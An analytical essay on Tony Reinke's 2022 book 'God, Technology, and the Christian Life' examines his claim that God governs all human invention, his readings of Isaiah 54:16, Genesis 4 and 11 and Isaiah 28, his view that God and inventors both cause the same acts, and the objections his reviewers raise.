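# Tony Reinke's "God, Technology, and the Christian Life" (2022): thesis and argument

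## The book and the question it asks

Tony Reinke's *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* (2022) is a work of Christian theology about human invention. Reinke argues that God governs everything people invent, including the inventions of unbelievers and those people use for harm. He says inventors find and combine materials, powers and natural laws that God put into creation, and make nothing from scratch. He concludes that Christians should thank God for technology but never look to it to save them.

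Reinke, born in 1977, is an evangelical in the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin and stresses God's rule over all events. According to Desiring God's *Tony Reinke Profile*, he trained as a journalist and became a Christian at 22. In 2012 he joined Desiring God, the ministry of the pastor John Piper, where he is a senior teacher and hosts the podcast *Ask Pastor John*. He comes from a family of inventors. His grandfather, a Nebraska farmer with eight years of schooling, and five great-uncles claimed three dozen patents among them, and farm sprinklers across the Midwest still carry the family name. Reinke opens the book with these men.

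### From ten pages to a book

*God, Technology, and the Christian Life* grew out of Reinke's earlier book on smartphone habits, *12 Ways Your Phone Is Changing You* (2017). In a talk on publication day, Reinke recalled that while writing the earlier book he looked for a basic Christian account of technology to build on and could not find one. He wrote his own ten-page account, "A Little Theology of Technology", and included it in that book. It defines technology as the reordering of raw materials for human purposes, which makes technologists of cooks, carpenters and novelists. It also sets out nine propositions that contain much of the later book's argument. Reinke holds that technology pushes back the effects of the fall, the first human sin and the curse that followed it, and that at the Tower of Babel it became a way to display human pride. He also holds that God governs all technology,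 even the Roman cross, an instrument of torture that God used to rescue the world. In this outline, history runs from a garden to a city, from Eden to the New Jerusalem of the book of Revelation, and God intended human invention as part of the way there.

Reinke then gave lectures, including one on Genesis 4 and the origins of industry in Seattle on 11 March 2020, the evening the city began to close down for Covid-19. He describes that evening in *We're Thinking about Technology All Wrong*, a January 2022 podcast interview with his publisher, Crossway. The book is also part of a longer plan. In the Center for Faith and Culture's *A Review of 'God, Technology, and the Christian Life' by Tony Reinke* (2022), Virginia pastor Jeff Mingee quotes a Facebook post in which Reinke says that his earlier books deal with tech problems, this one with gratitude, and a future one with stewardship. Reinke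 had already published most of his warnings about screens before this book.

Reinke's main question is how God relates to human technology. In a review with the same title as the book, Kenneth McMullen of Reformed Theological Seminary finds this refreshing, since most Christian discussions start from the believer's relationship with technology. Reinke thinks starting there gets people stuck, because Christians will never be clear about what to do with inventions until they know whether inventions come from God or from godless worldliness. In Christianity Today's *I Write Algorithms for a Living. God Doesn't Want Me to Quit* (2023), data scientist Collin Prather writes that, in Reinke's approach, new inventions raise few new questions and mostly call for fresh clarity about old priorities.

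### Two technologists in a valley

Reinke defines technology as "applied science and amplified power". The phrase covers any tool or skill that extends what people can do unaided, from a sling to a computer chip. He rejects the distinction some historians draw between simple tools and technology proper. Older writers took a similarly broad view. In the fifth century, Augustine praised God for human arts ranging from weaving and navigation to weapons, medicines and sauces. Jacob Bigelow's *Elements of Technology* (1829), which helped bring the word into use, covered writing, ventilation and food preservation.

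Reinke's main illustration is the duel of David and Goliath in 1 Samuel 17. Both men carry technology, so he thinks readers who set David's faith against Goliath's weapons get the story wrong. Goliath wears bronze armour and carries a spear with an iron head weighing six hundred shekels. King Saul tries to narrow the gap by dressing David in his own armour, but David takes it off because he has not tested it, a reason Reinke emphasises. A sword amplifies the strength of a man who has the technique to wield it. David does not have that technique yet, but he does have the technique for a sling, which concentrates the force of his arm in a single stone. On this reading, David is the better technologist even though his weapon is more primitive, because Goliath's equipment suits close fighting against several enemies and a sling has the advantage at a distance.

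Verse 45 seems to count against this reading, because David contrasts Goliath's sword, spear and javelin with the name of the Lord and does not mention his own sling. Reinke quotes the verse and answers that the sling is small enough to keep the attention on God. He agrees that the point of the story is that David's God wins, and that human skill is secondary. This concession does little damage to his argument, which only needs the story to show that a person can trust God and use a tool well at the same time. David's later life supports Reinke's view, since he keeps Goliath's sword and takes up armour himself.

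Ty Clark, who works at a technology company, complains in his Reformation21 review, also titled *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, that Reinke defines technology too broadly to explore details or say much about particular technologies. But the breadth helps Reinke's argument. Nobody lives without clothing, cooking or medicine, so on his definition a Christian can refuse particular technologies but not all technology. Still, being grateful for bandages does not by itself give a Christian reason to be grateful for nuclear weapons. To justify that, Reinke needs his further claims that God governs inventors and the materials they work with.

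### The technium

Modern technology is harder to put down than a single object like a sling. To explain why, Reinke divides its history into three stages of power, all of which people live with today. In the animate stage, people channel the strength of bodies, as when a driver with a leather lash turns the power of horses into the movement of wheels. In the inanimate stage, people directly control sources such as petrol, as a parent does when driving the family minivan. In the semiautonomous stage, systems run without constant human input, like an air conditioner with a thermostat or a "self-driving" car that still needs supervision.

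Reinke places every technology in the Bible in the animate stage. This is a little too simple, since Paul's ship in Acts 27 travels under sail and Reinke himself counts wind among the inanimate sources. But the broad point holds, so he has to apply lessons from slings and ploughs to machines that run on their own. To do this, he relies on continuity, describing all these advances as chapters of one story.

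Reinke calls the latest chapter the technium, a term he takes from Kevin Kelly, a cofounder of *Wired* magazine, for the sum of all technologies joined in one self-reinforcing system. New machines combine and inherit the strengths of old ones, a process Kelly compares to mating and evolution. Reinke is a creationist and rejects Darwin's account of living things, but he thinks the comparison fits machines. Very few technologies, if any, can therefore be removed from the system alone. Someone who throws away a smartphone still depends on the system of wires, roads, servers and generators it was part of.

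### What "tech optimist" means

Reinke sorts reactions to the technium into two camps. Religious people tend to be dystopians. They see a new Babel, a revolt that God either cannot stop or will not stop until he burns it all down, so the logical response is to join the Amish outside the city. Darwinists and posthumanists tend to be utopians, who look forward to a merger of human and machine. Reinke thinks both sides underestimate God. Both assume that faith and technology cannot flourish together, so the agnostic technocrat wants God out of the way and the Christian agrarian wants technology out of the way.

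Reinke's less lofty targets include the "wannabe agrarian", who disapproves of technology while owning an iPhone and driving an SUV, and the Christian who buys every new Apple device without considering the consequences.

Reinke calls himself a tech optimist, and his working title was *A Christian Optimist's Guide to Modern Technology*. His optimism rests on God, who sustains the world and governs what people make in it. He writes that it is "not optimistic in man". He worries about selfish motives in Silicon Valley and expects, based on Revelation, that the human story of technology will end badly. In the Crossway interview he reduces the matter to whether God is dead or God reigns. This optimism predicts very little about whether things will get better or worse over the next fifty years, and it could survive a technological catastrophe.

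Clark, reviewing the book in Reformation21, finds the term slippery for another reason. Later in the book Reinke attacks what he calls the Gospel of Technology, the belief that invention will deliver people from weakness and death, and most people would call that belief tech optimism. Clark asks when tech optimism becomes sinful. Reinke's own distinction implies that, in principle, it does so when hope moves from God to the invention, but it is less clear whether anyone can spot that point in daily life. The two camps may also differ less in practice than their names suggest. In Clearly Reformed's podcast episode *Technology Is Neither Good, nor Bad, nor Neutral* (2023), Reinke and Samuel James, a writer on the pessimist side, agreed that technology can be a gift from God and can also reshape people in harmful ways.

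### Common grace, and how theologians lost sight of it

Reinke presents his view as a recovery of the doctrine of common grace. In Reformed theology, common grace refers to the gifts God gives believers and unbelievers alike, such as skill, science and industry, while special grace is the grace by which God saves people through Christ.

In his publication-day talk, Reinke credits Calvin with three changes. Calvin removed the stigma from wealth, provided its owner used it for the good of others, and so made capital available for new industries. He also withdrew the church from judging scientific discoveries. Most importantly for Reinke, Calvin taught that the Holy Spirit, who gives Christians new life, also brings about discovery and invention among non-Christians.

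Reinke finds the fullest expression of this vision in Abraham Kuyper (1837–1920), a Dutch theologian and journalist who became prime minister. Kuyper lived through what Reinke considers the watershed of invention, the years from 1863 to 1913, when electric light, recorded music, cars, aeroplanes and radio all arrived. Reinke also lists photography, though it is decades older. He says that during these years Kuyper returned to Calvin and saw God governing human innovation through gifts of common grace.

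Two world wars and the Cold War then made it hard for theologians to speak of technology as a gift. A bomb could now burn 100,000 people in an instant, and they began to describe technology in the language of Babel, as power and domination. Reinke's example is C. S. Lewis. He admires Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* as a prophecy against scientific attempts to evade death, but says Lewis could barely see anything in technology that glorified God.

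Reinke calls this "my theory", and he is right to be tentative. The sequence is plausible, but one novelist is weak evidence for a change of mind across Protestant theology. Reinke himself describes Herman Bavinck (1854–1921), Kuyper's fellow Dutch theologian, as cautious about innovation, and Bavinck died long before the atomic bomb. In the same Crossway interview, Reinke traces much of the church's pessimism to a dislike of cities, a different and far older cause. The loss was also probably less complete than Reinke thought, which would make the gap he set out to fill narrower. Steve Bishop, in An accidental blog's *Review of God, Technology and the Christian Life* (2022), points to *Responsible Technology*, a 1986 book in which Egbert Schuurman and his co-authors held that technology is never neutral and that people must practise it under the lordship of Christ. Bishop regrets that Reinke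 draws so little on Schuurman.

### Six questions, nine texts, nine voices

Each of the six chapters has a question for its title. Reinke bases his argument on nine biblical passages, and Mingee's chapter-by-chapter account shows where he mainly uses each one.

| Chapter | Pages | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What Is Technology? | 11–32 | 1 Samuel 17 |
| 2. What Is God's Relationship to Technology? | 33–74 | Genesis 6 and 11; Isaiah 54:16–17 |
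| 3. Where Do Our Technologies Come From? | 75–152 | Genesis 4; Isaiah 28:23–29 |
| 4. What Can Technology Never Accomplish? | 153–192 | Psalm 20 |
| 5. When Do Our Technologies End? | 193–222 | Revelation 18 |
| 6. How Should We Use Technology Today? | 223–302 | Job 28 |

Chapters 3 and 6 fill 158 of the book's 292 pages. McMullen thinks chapter 3 weighs the book down and would have worked better if it were shorter. Reinke likes numbered lists, and Mingee, who admires the book, warns that the last chapter's fourteen points are a lot to take in.

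Reinke also describes the book as a roundtable with nine voices. Four are Calvin, Kuyper, Bavinck and Charles Spurgeon, the Victorian Baptist preacher, who was fascinated by new inventions and blunt about what they could never do. Two are Christian critics of technology: Jacques Ellul, a French philosopher who believed that every innovation brings more problems than solutions, and Wendell Berry, the American novelist and defender of rural life. The other three are Kelly, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the atheist historian Yuval Noah Harari. Kelly holds that God watches with surprise to see what people will invent next, which is nearly the opposite of Reinke's thesis.

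The nine figures at the table are less equal than that image suggests. McMullen observes that some are there more as foils than as sources, and Bishop, who hoped for more Kuyper and Bavinck, found them used only in passing. Clark regrets the absence of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. The omission is odd because Reinke's definition of technology resembles McLuhan's, and Reinke had quoted him in the smartphone book on the wheel as an extension of the feet.

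### The twelve myths

Reinke says he wants to refute twelve myths about technology that he encounters in the church. They are easier to understand when grouped by what they deny than in his single numbered list.

Five of the claims deny God's rule. Three are that God has nothing to do with improvements in human innovation, that he governs only virtuous technologies, and that people can unleash powers beyond his control. The other two are that non-Christian inventors cannot fulfil God's will and that God will send the most beneficial innovations through Christians.

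People who hold three of these views deny created potential, the idea that God put in the world what inventors later find there. One view is that innovation is something alien forced onto nature. Another is that God did not have the iPhone in mind at creation, and the third is that the discovery of atomic power was a mistake he never intended.

Another two views deny that God sets limits. On these views, humans decide what is possible in creation and nothing checks their innovation. The last two are mistakes about right use: that an innovation is good as long as it is useful, and that a Christian's flourishing depends on adopting or rejecting the technium.

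McMullen doubts that all twelve myths are common among average Christians, though he accepts most of them as misconceptions worth correcting. He thinks more people wrongly believe that technology is morally neutral, a view Reinke also rejects but does not put on the list. In the C.S. Lewis Institute's *The Impact of Technology on the Christian Life*, an interview recorded in November 2023, Reinke says he compiled the list while travelling to speak about smartphones and social media. He wrote down what parents, pastors and theologians said to him, which was often that Christians should just throw the iPhone away. But people who attend a talk on the dangers of phones are likely to be more worried than the rest of their congregation, so their comments don't show that the myths are common among average Christians.

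Reinke gives a better defence in his publication-day talk. He says Christians know that God is greater than Big Tech, but he fears that in practice many of them feel the opposite. If he is right, a myth could be common in a church even if nobody there would say it aloud.

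## God's rule over innovators: Isaiah 54:16

Reinke relies mainly on Isaiah 54:16 to answer Christians who feel in practice that Big Tech is stronger than God. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that it is the most "mind rattling" verse in the Bible on technology. In it, God says that he created both the smith, who blows on the coals and produces a weapon, and the ravager, who destroys. The chapter comforts Jerusalem, which the Babylonians had ruined, and in verse 17 God promises the city that no weapon made against it will succeed. Reinke concludes that God creates and governs the most powerful inventors of every age, including those who have no interest in him.

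Reinke starts with weapons for a pastoral reason. Many Christians, he writes, get stuck on the people behind nuclear power, rockets and modified genes, and assume that God doesn't govern them. He thinks these Christians will not thank God for the tens of thousands of harmless inventions they use every day until they give up that assumption.

### From the smith to Elon Musk

In the verse, God says he created both men, and the Hebrew is emphatic. Graham Ogden and Jan Sterk point out that God literally says "I, I have created" both times. Their handbook for Bible translators is the source of the text in Translation Insights & Perspectives' *Translation commentary on Isaiah 54:16*. Reinke also stresses the verb, *bara*, which Old Testament writers use only of God. He quotes the commentator J. A. Motyer, who says it expresses acts so great or so new that they require a divine agent. From this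 he infers that the makers and users of weapons "in any generation" need God as their maker.

The verb *bara* ("create") supports less than Reinke claims. It does show that God is the one acting. But *The Significance of the Rhetorical Ambiguity in Isaiah 54:16* (Amzallag and Yona, 2018) lists fifteen uses of it in Isaiah 40–55, where God also creates the earth, humankind and the people of Israel. If God created everyone, saying that he created smiths adds little. Reinke half concedes the point in a note to *Innovation Exists by God's Design*, Crossway's excerpt from his second chapter. He says there that the dramatic origin of the smith and ravager illustrates a larger claim, that God governs the vocational decisions of all his creatures. Nor does *bara* have to mean creation out of nothing, since the Israelites descended from Abraham in the ordinary way. *A Biblical Theology of Technology,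 Pt 1*, a church course handout based on Reinke's book, suggests that the verb does carry that meaning.

Reinke places the smith and the ravager in pagan societies, and jokes that San Francisco would look like part of the Bible Belt next to them. Isaiah does not say where the smith lives or what he worships, but the inference is reasonable because the weapons in question are those of Jerusalem's attackers. Reinke needs it to argue against the habit of measuring God's presence by counting believers. He cites Pew Research Center figures from 2014, in which evangelicals are 25.4 percent of American adults, 20 percent of Californians and 10 percent of San Franciscans.

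It is harder to get from a promise of protection to a claim about inventors in general. Ogden and Sterk read verse 16 as the reason for the promise. On their reading, attacks on Jerusalem will fail because God controls the people who make weapons and the people who use them. Amzallag and Yona say most scholars take the verse this way, though they dispute part of it. This reading helps Reinke because God can guarantee that every weapon used against one city will fail only if he controls every smith and soldier who might attack it. The Hebrew word for the smith's product can also mean any utensil or vessel. Amzallag and Yona think the line is about metalworking as a whole, but Ogden and Sterk think the word clearly means a weapon here.

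Reinke still goes further than Isaiah. The smith in the verse makes a weapon, but nothing suggests that he invented it rather than copying an old design, and the word "innovator" is Reinke's. The promise in verse 17 is also for "the servants of the LORD", so it gives no assurance about what a new weapon will do to anyone else. Babylonian weapons had already destroyed Jerusalem once. To reach the present day, Reinke relies on his wider doctrine of providence, God's continuous upholding and governing of everything that happens. Isaiah 54:16 vividly illustrates that doctrine for readers who already hold it, but others could accept that God controlled ancient smiths for Jerusalem's sake without extending the claim to modern innovators.

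Reinke applies the verse to Musk, who said in 2018 that he had sometimes worked 120 hours a week but was normally down to 80 or 90. In the Crossway excerpt, Reinke says God created Musk "to work like a farm mule", and that it doesn't matter whether his motive is wealth, power or prestige. He compares inventors who think their brilliance has freed them from God to a chess queen who believes she can move wherever she likes. He also applies the idea to countries, telling the C.S. Lewis Institute that a nation has many innovators because God has blessed or cursed it with them.

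### One act, two causes

If God creates the ravager to destroy, it is not obvious why the ravager is to blame. Reinke answers with concurrence, the doctrine that God and a person both cause the same human act. In a passage that Clark quotes in his review, Reinke calls God the "primary, but remote" cause and the person the secondary, near cause. Each causes the whole act, but at a different level. A common illustration is that Macbeth and Shakespeare both kill Duncan, one as a character in the play and the other as its author.

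In lines quoted in a review at The Gospel Coalition, Reinke says that God usually works through free will, not against it, by governing what people want: "Ravagers want to be ravagers." Philosophers call this kind of view compatibilism. It holds that an act is free if it comes from a person's own desires, even when something else determined those desires. Reinke adds that God governs good ends directly and evil indirectly. He still holds people responsible, writing that no sparrow falls apart from God's will, but that Christians who find a pile of dead sparrows under a wind turbine should start an environmental inquiry.

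Reinke's main example is the crucifixion. A smith forged three long metal spikes and a sledgehammer, and a soldier, the ravager in this case, used them to kill Christ. The smith wanted to make spikes, presumably for money. The soldier wanted to carry out the execution, or at least preferred it to disobeying orders. God overrode neither man's will, but on Reinke's account God was at work in what both of them did, for a purpose neither man knew, the rescue of sinners. Joseph also describes one event with two intentions in Genesis 50:20, when he tells the brothers who sold him into slavery that they meant evil but God meant good.

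Christians have unusually good grounds for reading the crucifixion this way, because the New Testament writers do. In Acts 2:23 Peter tells a crowd in Jerusalem that Jesus died by God's definite plan and that lawless men killed him. If both statements are true of the worst thing people have ever done with metal, then God's planning an act cannot by itself excuse the person who did it. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts Acts. However, Christians cannot learn from it what God intends by other weapons, because no comparable text names his purpose for the bombing of Hiroshima, as Peter could for the cross.

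### Babel

The Tower of Babel looks like a counterexample to God's rule over innovators, since God seems to notice the project late and hurry down to stop it. Reinke starts the story earlier, in Genesis 6, where God tells Noah to seal the ark with pitch. In Genesis 11 the people of Babel use tar as mortar for their tower, and Reinke thinks they wanted it waterproof. In his theory, they remembered the flood, meant to defy God and expected another flood as punishment, so they built high with fired bricks and tar. This goes beyond Genesis, where the builders talk about making a name for themselves and not being scattered, and never mention water. But Josephus, the first-century Jewish historian, also wrote that the builders used bitumen to keep water out.

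God then gives the builders different languages, and they disperse into separate cultures, which Reinke says still slow the spread of new inventions. Reinke thinks God wanted this dispersal from the start. God had told humanity to fill the earth, and the rebels who resisted that command end up carrying it out. Reinke told the C.S. Lewis Institute that God broke up one city to get 100,000.

In Genesis 11:6, God says that nothing the builders of Babel plan will now be impossible for them, which sounds like alarm. In a passage that Prather quotes in his Christianity Today review, Reinke answers that the builders' growing power threatens only the builders, because the more of it they concentrate, the more harm they can do to themselves and the world. The scholar Christopher Watkin reads the story similarly in Christianity Today (2023). He takes God's coming down for a closer look as a joke about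 how small the tower is, since God can already see it from where he is. He calls the confusion of languages a mercy, because God limits the damage and leaves the rebels alive with time to repent.

Reinke's descriptions of Babel are less consistent. In the book he writes that God "squashed" it, but in the 2023 interview he says it is a misreading to think that God got fed up with human technology and squashed it. Both can be true if God stopped the project but did not object to bricks, tar or cities. His statement on the Crossway podcast that God "hacks" Babel is more misleading, because a hacker breaks into a system that somebody else runs. If concurrence is true, God was governing the builders before he came down, and their revolt was already part of his plan.

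### Cain's family business

Reinke cites Genesis 4 as evidence that God gives inventions through unbelievers. Cain murders his brother Abel, and God protects Cain with a mark instead of having him killed. Six generations later, Cain's descendants start three industries. Jabal is the father of those who live in tents and keep livestock, Jubal is the father of musicians, and Tubal-Cain forges bronze and iron. Reinke thinks God spared Cain so that his family could produce these industries. He writes that God "chose to channel his common grace through Cain's lineage" (quoted in *A Biblical Theology of Technology, Pt 2*, another handout from the church course). Noah then carried the industries through the flood.

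Genesis does not make this connection. God gives the mark to stop anyone taking revenge on Cain, and the text reports the inventions without comment. The Old Testament scholar Maarten Paul (1996), in *Genesis 4:17-24*, surveyed two thousand years of commentary on these verses and found that readers had usually judged the inventions by the standards of their own culture. For centuries most readers were hostile. *Genesis Rabbah*, a fifth-century rabbinic commentary, says that Tubal-Cain perfected Cain's sin by forging the weapons Cain had lacked. There were exceptions, such as the medieval rabbi Nachmanides, who thought Lamech, the father of the three inventors, was very wise. Calvin was the first Christian in the survey to praise the inventions as gifts of God, and Kuyper took the idea further when European confidence was at its height. Reinke's reading belongs to this fairly late tradition.

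Genesis 4 is good evidence against the myth that God will send the best inventions through Christians. Its inventors all come from the family of Cain, the murderer, and none from the line of his brother Seth, in whose time people begin to call on the name of the Lord.

Andrew Wilson, a London pastor, starts from the same contrast in Christianity Today's *The Bible’s Challenge to Technofans and Technophobes* (2025), but his reading is darker. He counts six innovations in the chapter, including the city, and notes that they appear between two killers, Cain and the boastful Lamech. In his view, wicked people often introduce new tools out of greed, pride or lust for power, and the righteous then adopt them and often redeem them. For example, Abraham lives in a tent, and God later chooses to dwell in one, then in a temple with bronze and iron fittings.

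Wilson emphasises what God does with inventions after bad people have made them, while Reinke says that God gave the inventions. The two views are compatible, since Wilson also says that God created music, metal ores and physical laws. But Wilson wants Christians to ask who made a device and why, whereas Reinke thinks Musk's motives make no difference to how God uses him. Wilson also stays closer to Genesis, where inventions plainly begin among bad people and later serve good ends. Reinke has to draw God's purpose for Cain's descendants from outside Genesis, chiefly from Isaiah 54.

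### Whether God is surprised

According to Reinke, Kevin Kelly holds a form of open theism in which new inventions surprise God. Theologians use the term more broadly for the view that the future is partly open because people make free choices that God does not know for certain in advance.

Kelly is closer to Reinke than this label suggests. He told Christianity Today that technology "has its roots in God's work through the universe", and he has written that people can see more of God in a cell phone than in a tree frog. Reinke, who wants Christians to see God's glory in an iPhone as well as in a sunrise, could agree with much of this. They disagree about whether God planned the phone. An open theist can say that God never planned nerve gas, but cannot promise that God has already decided what the next such weapon will do. Reinke can promise this, but he must then explain how God governs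 the chemist who makes nerve gas without sharing the chemist's guilt.

### Is sin as inevitable as technology?

Clark thinks Reinke says too little about free will and sinful human nature. Reinke treats technology as inevitable, like natural resources there to be discovered, and makes God the primary cause of everything people do. Reinke also states that people are responsible for their actions, but Clark writes that without further nuance, it is hard to avoid the implication that sin is inevitable too. Clark agrees that God governs every human action, and cites the Westminster Shorter Catechism, a standard Reformed text, in support.

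Reinke's reply depends on secondary causes. An act can be certain to happen even though nobody forces the person who does it. If God had planned the crucifixion, the soldier was certain to drive in the spikes, but he still chose to do it. So Reinke can admit that sin is inevitable in the sense that God's plan includes it, while denying that anyone sins against their will. He can also say that technology and sin are inevitable for different reasons, because electricity was there to find whatever people wanted, while a murder happens only because somebody wants to commit it.

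Reinke also needs to separate governing an act from approving it. God governs an act if he includes it in his plan and directs where it leads, and he approves of it if it agrees with his commands. Isaiah 54:15, the verse just before the smith appears, supports this distinction. There God says of anyone who stirs up strife against Jerusalem that "it is not from me". Amzallag and Yona think this clashes with verse 16 and with Isaiah 45:7, where God claims to create calamity. They resolve this by arguing that God himself takes part in the smith's work at the forge, a minority reading that they link to a theory that Israel's God was originally a patron of metalworkers. A simpler reading is that the attack is not from God because he does not approve of it, although the attackers live and act under his rule. Similarly, in Isaiah 10, God wields Assyria against Israel like an axe and then punishes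 the Assyrian king for his arrogance.

Reinke's wording sometimes blurs the distinction between what God permits and what he approves of. He writes that even the scope of the ravager's destruction is "sanctioned by God", which can mean either. His comparison to a farm mule is also unfortunate, since nobody holds a mule morally responsible.

Reinke's distinction gives him a good answer to the charge that God endorses whatever he governs, and a fair answer to the charge that people are puppets. He has more trouble with a deeper version of Clark's worry, because he says that God governs people's wants. If God governs the ravager's wish to be a ravager, saying that the ravager acted on his own wish only raises the same problem about the wish. A lot therefore depends on what it means for God to govern evil "indirectly". The usual Reformed explanation, found in the Westminster Confession of 1646,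 is that God's providence extends even to sins but their sinfulness comes only from the creature. This will not satisfy people who think that responsibility requires a real ability to do otherwise.

Reinke also appeals to Romans 9, where the apostle Paul compares God to a potter. But Paul raises Clark's problem there himself when he imagines someone asking why God still finds fault if no one can resist his will. He replies that clay has no standing to question the potter. Paul is telling Christians to trust God, but he doesn't explain how a person can be guilty of something God planned.

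The distinction also makes gratitude for technology harder for Reinke to justify. If God governs acts he hates, then his governing an invention is not enough reason for Christians to be thankful for it. They can thank God for what he did through the cross without thanking him for the soldier's cruelty. To justify gratitude for electricity or nuclear power, Reinke has to find something good in the inventions themselves, and he looks for it in the materials and powers that God put into creation.

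## What creation makes possible, and what it rules out

Reinke thinks Christians can thank God for an invention because God supplied everything that went into it. He compares technology to "playing in a sandbox that someone else made". Children can dig, sort and build there, but they didn't make the sand and can only build what it will hold up. In a passage quoted by Clark, Reinke calls inventors "discoverers, separators, mergers, replicators, copyists, and refiners". He leaves out "creators" because only God makes things out of nothing.

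Inventors also combine older inventions, which is how the technium grows. The iPhone combines a camera, a telephone and a computer, each of which developed from earlier inventions. All of these ultimately depend on metals, heat and electric charge, which nobody invented. Reinke draws here on the economist W. Brian Arthur, who argues that every technology uses some natural effect. In a passage quoted in *A Biblical Theology of Technology, Pt 2*, Reinke repeats Arthur's remark that people would have developed different technologies in a universe with different phenomena. Arthur's point is about engineering, and Reinke adds the theological claim that God chose the phenomena.

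If the possibilities already exist in creation, people working separately should sometimes find the same ones, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did. Both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Reinke says that God sends innovations "through geniuses and by inevitability". An atheist could accept the inevitability, since coincidences like this show only that inventors are exploring the same world. Reinke bases his belief in a creator on Genesis 1 and doesn't try to prove it from the history of invention.

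Reinke argues that people should use the materials in creation, against some other Christians who treat it as a garden to look at and not touch. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that on their view people should admire the tar bubbling up from the sand in the Middle East and never refine it. His best biblical answer is Deuteronomy 8:9, where Moses promises the Israelites a land with iron in its stones and copper in its hills. Ore is useless to people who won't mine and smelt it, so Moses must have expected the Israelites to do so.

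### Lightning and smartphones

Reinke's favourite discovery is electricity. In the mid-eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin proposed that lightning was the same thing as the small shock people can give each other by touch. In Reinke's telling, the British laughed at him, so Franklin flew a kite in a storm and put his knuckle to a key on the string. Reinke sets the story in Boston, though Franklin had left for Philadelphia nearly thirty years earlier.

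Reinke says Franklin proved "that God invented electricity". Franklin's experiment showed only that lightning is electrical, but that is enough to support Reinke's sandbox metaphor, because it means electricity occurred in nature long before anyone wired a house.

The discovery also started a religious dispute. If God speaks or punishes through lightning, a lightning rod looks like an attempt to thwart him. In 1755 the Boston minister Thomas Prince suggested that rods drew electricity into the ground and helped cause earthquakes. In Desiring God's *Harnessing the Lightning*, a talk given in Silicon Valley, Reinke asks whether a rod on a church steeple is an act of faith or of unbelief, and looks for the answer in the book of Job. His idea of created potential already suggests an answer. A rod works because metal carries current to the ground, and if God made the lightning, he also gave metal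 that property. Someone who puts up a rod uses one part of creation for protection against another, as people do when they roof a house.

His other regular example is the smartphone, which contains about sixty chemical elements that people extract from the ground and refine. He told the Christian broadcaster CBN that these elements were in the world "from the beginning of time", so nobody imposed the smartphone on creation. In McMullen's summary, Reinke sees all innovation as organic because it springs from patterns in creation.

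The sixty elements show that a phone was always possible. Reinke also believes that God had the iPhone in mind when he made the world, a claim he draws from his doctrine of providence. The elements can't establish that claim, because they are also consistent with the view that God stocked the world and then left people to experiment.

### The farmer in Isaiah 28

Reinke also thinks God teaches inventors what to do with the materials, and his main text for this is Isaiah 28:23–29. In this passage, a farmer stops ploughing once the ground is level and starts to sow. He scatters dill and cumin, then plants wheat in rows, barley in its own place and emmer, another kind of wheat, around the border. He knows how to do this because "his God teaches him". At harvest he beats out dill with a stick and cumin with a rod, since a threshing sledge or a cartwheel is too heavy for them. He drives a cart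 over the grain for bread, but stops before he crushes it. Isaiah says this too comes from the Lord.

Reinke thinks God teaches Isaiah's farmer through the soil and the crops, though Isaiah doesn't say how the teaching happens. A farmer who ruins his cumin by driving a cart over it uses a rod the next year. Prather, in Christianity Today, compares this to the children's game Marco Polo, with people asking God what is possible and God answering through the material world. Kuyper had likewise written that God teaches people through endless experiments.

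The church handout lists three reasons Reinke gives for extending the passage from farmers to engineers. Farming came first and fed the people who invented other things, all later technologies developed from earlier ones, and every innovation, like farming, follows patterns in creation. The third reason is the strongest. The first two show that modern technology depends on farming, but not that God taught it, since a person can learn arithmetic from a good teacher and then devise a fraud alone. But if the farmer learns from God because some methods work in the created world and others don't, a chemist learns from God in the same way. According to Mingee, Reinke applies the principle to the researchers who developed Covid-19 vaccines.

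Calvin had made the same extension. Commenting on verse 26, he says that God gave people all the useful arts, and that if this is true of farming it must be even truer of medicine, astronomy and geometry. But he calls this "a passing observation" and thinks the passage is mainly about judgment. Just before it, Isaiah has warned the rulers of Jerusalem that destruction is coming on the whole land. Calvin explains that God varies the timing and severity of his punishments, as a farmer varies his work. Ploughing and threshing are both rough, but the farmer does them for the sake of the crop and knows when to stop. On this reading, Isaiah is telling a threatened people that God won't punish them for ever.

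Others read the passage as being about farming first. According to an article summarised by Christian Study Library, people in recent debates about faith and science treat the farmer's instruction as general revelation, which is what God makes known to everyone through creation. Its author concludes that the passage has a literal sense.

The two readings are compatible, and Calvin held both. The parable depends on the literal claim, because Isaiah's hearers can trust God to know when to stop punishing if God taught the farmer when to stop threshing. So Reinke can fairly use the passage to say that practical skill comes from God. It is weaker support for what he says about innovation, since Isaiah's farmer may be following his grandfather's methods. Isaiah admires the farmer's sense of proportion. Part of what God teaches him is not to drive a cart over cumin, though nothing in nature stops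 him from doing it.

### Delving too deep

Reinke argues, in a line Clark quotes, that if God did not want people to discover something, "he simply didn't code it into the pattern of his creation". He is answering "technologically timid" Christians, who he thinks fear that scientists will uncover a power God meant to keep hidden. In his view, they fear something like what happens in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where the dwarves of Moria mine so deep that they wake the Balrog, a demon of fire.

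If Reinke is right that God plans everything, God did not leave any dangerous power in creation by oversight. But people who worry about delving too deep are mostly worried about the harm such a power could do, and God's foreknowledge does not reduce that harm.

The inference is weaker if "want" means "approve of". One difficulty is that in Genesis, God plants the tree of the knowledge of good and evil within Adam's reach in Eden and forbids him to eat from it, though its fruit is as much a part of creation as uranium is. Reinke could reply that he is talking only about discovery, and that God never forbade Adam to know the tree was there. This distinction is fair, but it leaves open what people may do with what they discover.

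Atomic power is the hardest case. Reinke includes among his twelve myths the idea that its discovery was a mistake God never intended. In his publication-day talk, *Is Technology Holy or Worldly?*, he lists uranium among God's generous gifts, along with oil, gas and silicon.

The physics fits the sandbox image. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. People did not invent this process, which once kept going without human help in natural uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon. To make a uranium bomb, people had to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, because it makes up less than 1 percent of the natural supply. Weapons makers typically enrich uranium until it is about 90 percent uranium-235, then build a device that combines enough of it fast enough to explode.

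If God made matter, he made it in a way that allows for the atomic bomb. Reinke would also say that God intended the bomb, in the sense that God's plan includes everything that happens. The properties of uranium don't support that claim, because God could have given atomic nuclei their properties for the sake of sunlight and still have planned what people would do with them, as Christians believe he planned the crucifixion.

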